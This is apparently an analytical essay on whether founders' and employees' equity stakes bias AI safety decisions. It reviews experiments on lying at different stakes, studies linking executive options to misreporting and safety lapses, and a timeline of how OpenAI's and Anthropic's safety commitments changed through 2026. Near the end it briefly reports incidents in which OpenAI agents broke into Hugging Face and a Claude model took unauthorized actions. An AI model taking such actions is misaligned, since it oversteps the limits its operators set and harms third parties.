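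The exception is relevant to AI companies because an unsafe product also harms somebody. Across all the advice games that Gerlach and colleagues reviewed, the share of false messages was about one percentage point higher for each extra dollar the liar could gain, and about one point lower for each extra dollar the victim could lose. If a launch could earn a manager more and also hurt other people more, the larger gain would tempt her and the larger harm would restrain her. The harm would probably restrain her less than it did the players, because it is less certain. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, so their estimates are rough.

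In an experiment by Zoe Rahwan and her colleagues, 2,015 people recruited online reported the results of ten coin flips for a top prize of $0.10, $0.50, $5 or $50 (Rahwan, 2022, *Dishonesty*, doctoral thesis). The largest prize was 500 times the smallest, but reported wins rose by less than 5% between them. For someone who would have claimed six wins out of ten, that is less than a third of one extra win.

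The size of the prize had a larger effect on how much people then gave to charity. When the researchers invited them to donate some of their winnings, people were about equally likely to donate at every prize level, but they gave a smaller share of larger winnings. *High stakes*, the published article, reports that people who had resisted cheating for the $50 prize gave a smaller fraction of their earnings. Rahwan and her colleagues interpret this as moral licensing, in which people use their honesty about a large sum as an excuse to be less generous.

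People may also give away a smaller share of larger sums. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, 516 people decided what share of a lottery prize they would donate before they knew whether they had won. The share fell as the prize rose from 5 to 100 to 1,000 euros, although nobody had done anything honest or dishonest beforehand. The largest prize was roughly a month's salary for people their age, and they still promised about 20% of it. Anthropic's founders promised a much larger share of a much larger sum.

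Rahwan also compared bank employees who could win shopping vouchers for themselves with others who could win a donation to a charity associated with the bank. The sample was 1,178 employees in the Asia-Pacific region, and the most anyone could win was about $140. The two groups were about equally honest. This weakens the argument that a founder who has pledged most of her shares to charity has little reason to distort her judgment. However, only two of the 27 financial institutions that Rahwan approached agreed to take part, and she suspects that those with the most to hide refused.

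### Why a larger prize may not produce more lies

People who lie may pay a price that Becker's model leaves out, because they think less of themselves or worry about what others will think. In a 2017 paper, Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy argue that the worry grows with the prize. Their account amounts to a rule:

a person lies if the prize > discomfort at lying + fear of looking like a liar

One study used two versions of a die game to test whether larger prizes increase lying. In the ordinary version, people reported what they had rolled, and a larger prize did not increase lying. In the other version, people thought of a number, rolled the die and said whether the two matched. Nobody could prove that a participant had thought of a different number, and lying increased with the prize.

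Suppose, for example, that lying causes a person as much discomfort as losing $3. If nobody can find out, she won't lie for $1 but will lie for $5 or $50. Now suppose she also fears exposure, and that this fear always equals the value of the prize. She then won't lie for any of these amounts, because the fear cancels out the prize and the discomfort remains.

Abeler and colleagues found support for this account in experiments with more than 1,600 people. Participants drew a ball from an urn and reported whether it was the kind that paid more. When the researchers raised the share of higher-paying balls from 10% to 60%, the proportion of participants who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. The prize was the same, but a claim to have won had become much more believable. People also lied less when the researchers could see the true result.

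People can also feel discomfort only later. In Rahwan's coin experiment, the 169 people who cheated the most had expected to feel little guilt. A day later, they were the only group that felt significantly less moral than before. A person who underestimates the discomfort will lie more readily than the rule implies.

If Kajackaite and Gneezy are right, the size of a stake should matter most for decisions that nobody can check. Like motivated reasoning, larger stakes should then affect judgments of whether a test result was good enough more than claims that a team ran the test, which records could disprove. No researcher has tested this with safety decisions.

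All of these experiments also involve people who know they are lying. A motivated reasoner believes what she says, so discomfort and fear of exposure don't deter her, and a larger stake might bias her judgment even though it would not make her lie. There is little evidence on whether it does. In the E-Settle experiment, the type of pay had no clear effect on private estimates, but only a few dollars were at stake.

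### A game show with jackpots up to £100,150

*Does the truth come naturally?* (2016) summarizes earlier research on how payment size affects behavior. Introducing a small payment changes how people behave, but increasing it makes little further difference until the stakes approach a month's salary. Some researchers have found a change at that point, while others have found none. Much of the work on very large stakes concerns bargaining and cooperation rather than lying, and researchers often did it in poorer countries, where they could afford to offer several weeks' wages.

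Stakes were larger on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where two finalists each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines the choices of 574 finalists, who played for an average of £13,416. About a fifth of them faced a jackpot larger than the median British annual salary. The largest was £100,150, which one finalist stole from another who had chosen to split.

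Contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake. When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73.4% chose to split, compared with about 45% for larger amounts. The rate was essentially flat above £1,500, so contestants playing for £50,000 behaved much like those playing for £2,000.

Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that several hundred pounds, though a lot for a few minutes' work, seemed like "peanuts" beside the sums contestants had hoped to win. In the early episodes, when contestants had seen little of the show, they were more likely to split a given jackpot if it could have been much larger. Doubling the largest possible jackpot raised the rate of cooperation by more than 12 percentage points. Contestants seem to have judged a jackpot by comparing it with other amounts in the game.

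Contestants on the show could talk to each other before choosing, and 53% explicitly promised to split. The promise wasn't binding, but van den Assem and colleagues estimate that people who made one were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than similar people who did not. Promises therefore helped predict behavior even with thousands of pounds at stake, but they may not have caused it, since people who already intended to split had more reason to promise.

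The rules of a game show allow stealing and the audience expects it, so it is not misconduct. Contestants also made the choice only once, without years of gradual adjustment beforehand. Even the largest jackpot, about $175,000, was less than a hundred-thousandth of an Anthropic founder's stake at the offer price.

### Why options reward risk more than shares do

Studies of executives involve larger sums, but many of them concern options, which create a different incentive from shares. The fixed price at which an option lets its owner buy a share is called the exercise price. On the day the option expires,

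value of an option = share price − exercise price, or zero if that is negative

Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $83 and its managers must decide whether to launch a model before they finish testing it. If they wait, the price stays at $83. If they launch, the price is equally likely to rise to $103 or to fall to $43 because of an accident. On average, the launch would lower the price to $73.

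| What the manager owns | Value if she waits | If the launch goes well | If it goes badly | Average if she launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $83 | $103 | $43 | $73 |
| One option, exercise price $83 | $0 | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| One option, exercise price $5 | $78 | $98 | $38 | $68 |

A manager who owns a share loses $10 on average by launching. A manager with a recent option gains $10 on average, even though the launch is a bad bet for the company, because she gains if the price rises but loses nothing if it falls. With an older option, which lets her buy at $5, she loses $10 like the shareholder, because the option would protect her only if the price fell below $5.

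Anthropic's founders mostly own shares. Options and stock units that vest soon make up only about 1% of each founder's reported holding. An employee who received options when the price was very low is in nearly the same position. Studies that attribute recklessness to options therefore have little relevance to founders, and would apply most closely to someone who had just received options at today's price.

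However, a shareholder can lose the whole value of her shares but is not liable for harm beyond that. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. A founder with a large block of shares has good reason to be careful about ordinary business mistakes. In a catastrophe larger than the company, the fall in her shares' value would reflect only part of the harm, however many she owns.

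### Executive pay and misreported accounts

Company accounts depend partly on estimates, such as how many customers will eventually pay their bills. Managers can use these estimates to make profits look higher than the cash coming in would suggest. In 2006 Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon reported that large American companies relied more on such estimates when a larger part of the chief executive's potential pay depended on the share price. In years when companies relied heavily on these estimates, chief executives exercised unusually large numbers of options, and they and other insiders sold more shares.

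The same year, Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia studied S&P 1500 companies that had to correct published accounts. Companies were more likely to have misreported if their chief executive's options gained more from a rise in the share price. Burns and Kedia found no significant link with the chief executive's shares, restricted stock, or salary and bonus. They suggest that an executive with options has less to lose if someone discovers the misreporting and the price collapses, which matches the table above.

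In these comparisons, equity and misreporting could occur together without one causing the other, because fast-growing companies in volatile industries tend to pay executives in equity and may also have accounts that are harder to get right. Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker tried to address this in 2010 by matching each chief executive with others who ran similar companies but had different equity incentives. They compared how often the companies corrected their accounts or faced shareholder lawsuits or regulatory action over their accounting. Stronger equity incentives were no longer linked to more irregularities and, if anything, were linked to fewer.

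Matching can account only for features that researchers can measure, which leaves out an executive's character and how closely the board pays attention. All of these studies except the one on accounting estimates also count only misreporting that came to light. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that owning more of a company makes its leader less honest.

In 2013 Armstrong and Larcker, with Gaizka Ormazabal and Daniel Taylor, offered an explanation that could reconcile some of the results. Misreporting raises the share price but also makes it riskier, and an executive with a great deal of wealth in the company might dislike that risk. The researchers measured executives' gains from a higher price separately from their gains from a more volatile one. Misreporting was strongly linked to gains from volatility, which come mainly from options. Once the researchers accounted for those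 gains, they no longer found a link between misreporting and gains from a higher price.

Other researchers disagree about shares. Shane Johnson, Harley Ryan and Yisong Tian reported in 2009 that executives of companies that committed fraud had stronger financial incentives than executives elsewhere, and that most of the difference came from shares they were free to sell. The evidence against options is therefore stronger than the evidence against shares, but shares may also do harm.

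### Recalls, injuries and cuts in investment

A 2015 study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak is more relevant to safety than the accounting research. It covered companies that make products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options later had more product safety problems. The researchers argue that options make executives less cautious. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer.

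This is the most relevant field study for AI companies, and its result for founders is evidence against treating them like hired executives. A founder may care more about the company's reputation, or may already own so much that another grant of options makes little difference. But the study can't rule out that boards choose options when they want faster growth, and that growth could itself lead to more recalls.

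Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied pressure from the stock market rather than from an executive's own holdings. In a 2017 paper, they compared injury records from American workplaces with whether each company had met analysts' profit forecasts. In years when a company met or only just beat the forecasts, about one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness at work, compared with one in 27 in other years, a difference of about 12%. Employees also had heavier workloads when companies met or just beat forecasts, and the companies cut more of the spending that managers can postpone.

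Some managers probably reached the target by pushing employees harder. A busy year could raise both profits and accidents, but then the companies that beat the forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, and their injury rates were lower. The effect was smaller where unions were stronger, or where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums by more.

Managers can count workplace injuries, and their employees see them happen. If companies let safety slip to meet a forecast even then, they face less restraint with AI, where the danger is uncertain and falls on strangers. The study doesn't show that the managers' own shares caused the lapses, since missing a forecast also threatens their jobs and reputations.

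Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen isolated the effect of personal holdings in a study of vesting published the same year. Companies set the vesting dates for a chief executive's shares and options years in advance, so the dates have little to do with the company's investment opportunities in a given quarter. In quarters when more equity vested, spending on research and development and on equipment grew more slowly. Chief executives were also more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts.

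Cutting research raises this quarter's profits at the expense of later ones, which benefits someone who is about to sell shares. The cut isn't necessarily wrong, since some projects aren't worth their cost. But safety testing is like research in that it costs money now and the benefit comes later or is invisible. The result also suggests that it matters when people can sell, as well as how much they own. At Anthropic, the pressure would probably be greatest as the lock-up ends.

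### What another billion is worth

A common objection to worrying about founders' wealth is that another billion dollars means little to a billionaire. This is true of consumption, since an employee who gains $1 million may be able to buy a house, while a founder with $20 billion can already buy almost anything. A 2018 survey of more than 4,000 millionaires by Grant Donnelly and colleagues found that those with more than about $10 million were only modestly happier than those with less.

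How far the objection goes depends on how quickly the value of money declines. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, only percentage changes matter:

loss of satisfaction = log(old wealth) − log(new wealth)

A founder with $20 billion in shares and an employee with $10 million, neither with any other wealth, would then be equally unhappy if the share price fell by 10%. Another $1 billion would please the founder as much as another $500,000 would please the employee. Both would have the same incentive to protect the share price.

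If the value of extra money declines faster than this as people get richer, the objection is much stronger. Under another formula economists use, in which satisfaction equals −1 divided by wealth, the same 10% fall hurts the founder only one two-thousandth as much as it hurts the employee. Nobody has measured which formula is right for people this rich.

Both formulas also assume that people want money to spend, but the rich may want it for other reasons, such as status. In the game show, people judged a sum by comparing it with what else they might have won. In research on another show, *Deal or No Deal*, classroom volunteers made similar choices whether the average prize was 40 or 400 euros, and their choices were much like those of contestants who played for an average of 400,000 euros. If founders compare their wealth with other founders', and employees compare theirs with their colleagues',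 a billion could matter as much to a founder as a much smaller sum does to an employee.

Another is control, because the higher a company's share price, the fewer new shares it has to sell to raise cash. If a company worth $1.5 trillion raises $50 billion by selling new shares, the new investors own about 3.2% of it. If the price has halved first, they own about 6.3%. A high share price also helps a company recruit staff and buy computing power, which gives its leaders more influence over how AI develops. Someone who wants that influence for unselfish reasons still has a reason to protect the price.

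The objection is weaker still for a founder who wants to protect the value of a charitable pledge. A second mansion benefits its owner less than the first, but a charity that saves lives can usually do almost as much good with its second billion as with its first.

No study covers stakes of tens of billions of dollars. The executives in the field studies mostly had millions or tens of millions in their companies, and the measures researchers use barely distinguish between larger fortunes. Bergstresser and Philippon, for example, took the amount a chief executive gains when the share price rises by 1% and divided it by that gain plus salary and bonus. For someone who earns $1 million a year in salary and bonus, the result is about 91% with $1 billion in shares and 99.5% with $20 billion. There are also too few founders with tens of billions for a reliable statistical comparison.

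The field evidence applies better to senior staff. The average Anthropic employee's holding and the manager's $10 million are both within the range held by executives in these studies. Unlike a founder, the manager could also lose her job over a missed launch.

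## How commitments changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety promises and later rewritten them. The table lists the main changes in date order. "Weaker" means the company became free to do something it had promised not to do, which isn't necessarily a sign of drift. "Stronger" means it took on a new obligation or acted more cautiously than its rules required. "Mixed" covers changes that did both, and "unclear" covers changes that outsiders could reasonably read either way.

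Neither company has published a history of its founders' holdings, so the last column is a rough estimate. It multiplies the company's reported valuation at each date by a recent ownership percentage (1.4% for an Anthropic founder and 3.5% for OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman). The Anthropic figures are probably too low, because new investors have reduced the founders' percentages over time. Before October 2025, Brockman held a limited claim on profits, not ordinary shares, so the OpenAI figures for that period are even rougher.

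| Date | Company | Change | Effect on commitments | One founder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Drops its wish to share plans openly, but promises to help a safer rival | Mixed | None |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Creates a for-profit arm with capped returns | Mixed | Not public |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Promises 20% of its computing power for long-term safety | Stronger | $1 billion |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes a policy that includes a promise to pause | Stronger | $60 million |
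| May 2024 | OpenAI | Disbands the team that was to use the computing power | Weaker | $3 billion |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Makes its policy more flexible | Mixed | $260 million |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival does without them | Weaker | $10.5 billion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows a security standard | Weaker | $860 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Removes the cap on returns, and accepts new safety conditions | Mixed | $17.5 billion |
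| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the unconditional promise to pause, and adds public risk reports | Mixed | $5.3 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its trustees demand an outside review | Stronger | $5.3 billion |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes principles that omit the promise to help a safer rival | Unclear | $30 billion |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Redefines a danger threshold | Unclear | $14 billion |
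| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delays training its next model | Stronger | $20 billion |

Financial stakes are larger in the table's later rows because both companies became far more valuable. Any later change would have coincided with larger stakes, whatever its cause, so the table can't show that the stakes caused the changes.

### OpenAI's founding promises

When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said they wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI was a nonprofit, so nobody could own shares in it. The mission statements in its 2016 and 2017 annual filings included the same goal, along with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Fortune, 2026).

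Willison, a programmer who compared the filings word by word, points out that in 2018 OpenAI dropped the sentence about sharing. The idea dates back to at least January 2016, when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote in an email to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI therefore weakened one of its first commitments when nobody there had shares to protect.

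The later edits are harder to judge. OpenAI added the word "safely" to the statement in its 2022 filing. In the filing for 2024, it removed that word and the phrase about financial return, keeping only the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had been using that sentence elsewhere since 2018, so it may only have been making its documents consistent. But in 2024 it also announced a plan to issue ordinary shares.

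In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said its primary fiduciary duty, meaning its duty to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. It also promised to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and others with a stake in the company.

In the Charter's most demanding promise, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Keeping this promise could cost OpenAI's shareholders most of the value of their shares. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, so it can avoid the obligation by concluding that no rival is.

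### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. If a first-round investor put in $10 million and her share of the profits came to $3 billion, she would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

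OpenAI added rules to protect the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake at once, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, such as payouts. Three of the eight board members at the time, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company.

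The 2019 change gave employees a personal stake in OpenAI's profits, which the 2015 structure had ruled out, but set written limits on it. The profit cap did little to reduce the temptation to put profit first in ordinary decisions, because investors who have not reached the cap gain as much from an extra dollar of profit as they would without one. The cap was meant for a future in which OpenAI became so successful that it captured a large part of the world's income.

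The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. On that schedule,

cap after n years = 100 × 1.2ⁿ times the investment

so investors who could once have received 100 times their money could receive about 619 times after ten years. Each yearly rise looks modest, but the total after ten years is more than six times the original limit.

### The promise of computing power

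In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. At OpenAI's valuation that year, 3.5% of the company was worth about $1 billion.

The promise was more specific than most, but it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the promised 20% would amount to only 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could keep its promise while devoting a shrinking share of its resources to the problem.

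Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it, with three years left on the promise of computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that the team never received the promised 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The team's computing use is not public, so outsiders can't measure the shortfall.

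In the same month, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity that had already vested if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would remove the provision, and the company released former employees from the promise. Two months later Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said the company would stop. Anthropic now commits in its safety policy not to use such clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns. Both companies corrected these agreements after outsiders had drawn attention to them.

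### Ordinary shares and new principles

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which ruled out releasing any model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The change still weakened the policy, because OpenAI's obligations now depended partly on how its competitors behaved.

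OpenAI was also trying to remove the profit cap. In December 2024 it proposed to issue ordinary shares and end the nonprofit's control of the business, arguing that investors putting in this much money wanted conventional equity. Former employees, law professors and AI researchers objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, arguing that the founders had made OpenAI a nonprofit because they believed the public would be harmed if a commercial company built AGI. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

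OpenAI still removed the cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the price rises far enough. Altman received no shares.

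Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that all the caps together came to $1 trillion and that investors and employees were paid first. Leaving aside the nonprofit's right to extra shares,

nonprofit's money with the cap = total payout − $1 trillion

nonprofit's money with shares = 26% of total payout

If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and would now receive $260 billion. At about $1.35 trillion, it would receive the same amount under either arrangement. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap and would now receive $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if AI is as lucrative as OpenAI's founders expected, which is the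 outcome the cap was designed for.

The restructuring therefore weakened the commitment to limit private gain. But as one of their conditions, the attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters.

In April 2026 Altman published a statement, *Our principles* (2026), that kept the Charter's mission but left out the promise to stop competing with a safer project. Instead he wrote that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't say in the statement whether the new principles replaced the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the older promise may still stand. Altman also cited the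 company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of caution that turned out to be misplaced.

### Brockman's journal and the Musk trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit he had helped found. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. His lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal, where Brockman wrote in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that one of the lawyers, Steven Molo, asked Brockman about the entry and why he had not given most of his gains, by then worth nearly $30 billion, to the nonprofit.

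Brockman wrote the sentence about two years before OpenAI had any equity to hand out, while its founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company. It is direct evidence that he was thinking about personal wealth while he helped decide OpenAI's structure. But it is a question rather than a plan, and it doesn't mention safety. It can't show what he would have decided if he had expected to earn nothing. He has also described his aims differently, in a statement quoted in the open letter: "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity."

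In May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's case. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that they found he had sued after the legal deadline, and that the judge then dismissed the case. Because the deadline applies whether or not a claim is true, the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise, and the verdict is not evidence about their motives.

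At trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that no traditional nonprofit could have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had supported a commercial structure while he was involved with OpenAI. Musk had his own financial interest in the outcome because he owns a rival AI business.

### Anthropic's early policies

Anthropic's first public statements suggested that it would avoid speeding up AI progress. In March 2023 it said it rarely published research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also held back the first version of Claude in 2022. By late 2026 its models ranked among the strongest in the world. Late that year, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argued that a leading company could do more to pull its rivals toward safer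 practices. Because Anthropic had expressed a wish and not a promise, it is unclear whether building these models broke a commitment.

Anthropic's clearest early commitment was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Under its if-then rules, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would force its teams to treat safeguards as launch requirements and encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. At the company's 2023 valuation, 1.4% of Anthropic was worth about $60 million.

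Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the rule that Anthropic would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. But it extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far from a danger threshold. It also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

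Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. Such evidence could justify an honest revision, since testers know from experience whether a schedule works. The second change is harder to defend as neutral. Outsiders can check the result of a test chosen in advance, but a general argument leaves more room for the motivated reasoning that experiments find in people with a stake.

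Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, released on May 14, narrowed the security standard for ASL-3 so that the company no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's protections, and that few employees could steal a model.

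Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the ASL-3 standard. It had loosened one part of the standard just before first applying it, as one would expect of people with a financial stake. But Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, and it adopted the rest of the standard as a precaution, earlier than its rules strictly required.

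### The promise to pause, rewritten

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, twelve days after the company raised money at a $380 billion valuation. Each founder's stake was then worth about $5 billion or more. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

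Anthropic says it earlier committed to putting safeguards in place "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new version separates what Anthropic intends to do whatever its competitors do from what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. Its rules apply once a model is "highly capable", meaning it can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The table compares these rules with the original promise.

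| Situation | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead over every rival | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close, and all of them have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

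The last row describes the race Anthropic says it is worried about, so the promise no longer applies when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice. The first two rows also require strong or clear evidence about rivals, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. When it doesn't know, it has no obligation to stop. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic only had to know whether its own safeguards were ready.

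Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said its thresholds for dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials gave results only after newer models had come out. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone, citing a RAND report's conclusion that protecting models against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

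These reasons are public, and people without shares in Anthropic could agree with them. The argument that a careful company would fall behind is the usual argument for staying in the race, and the same premises need checking. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise before having to choose between the promise and its lead. Its text is consistent with either candor about a promise it expected to break or an attempt to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it.

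Mowshowitz criticized the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. He agreed that the earlier policy had led to better safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies.

Anthropic also took on new duties in version 3.0. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. If Anthropic justifies a decision by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding". Version 3.0 makes it easier for outsiders to learn about dangers, but Anthropic now promises to do less about them.

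### Four more revisions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the five months to July 2026, as many times as in the previous two and a half years. In version 3.1, it stated that it might pause even when the appendix didn't require a pause. In version 3.2, at the end of April, it let the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Both changes made the policy stricter, or at least clearer.

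Version 3.4, in July, is harder to classify. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI starts to speed up its own development, which it counts as reached if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. The new version specified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend would probably continue, so it would not be the sudden acceleration the threshold was designed to catch. This reasoning is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. The same version reduced the group that must see unredacted risk reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version.

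The new definition soon mattered. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models and has no stake in Anthropic, examined much the same data as the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic was more confident that they had not.

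Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents for Anthropic's share sale. In the first amended version, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, nine days before the listing, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated November 9, it wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Telling investors about the threshold just before the share sale was not an obvious way to protect the price.

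### The listing and the training delay

The listing on November 19 did not change the wording of the safety policy, though NPR reported critics' view that Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success would now be tested. By then both companies had stopped some training in response to a safety problem. In July Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorized actions.

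The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 runs from November until at least January and applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it had at the time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had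 also paused the general release of new advanced models.

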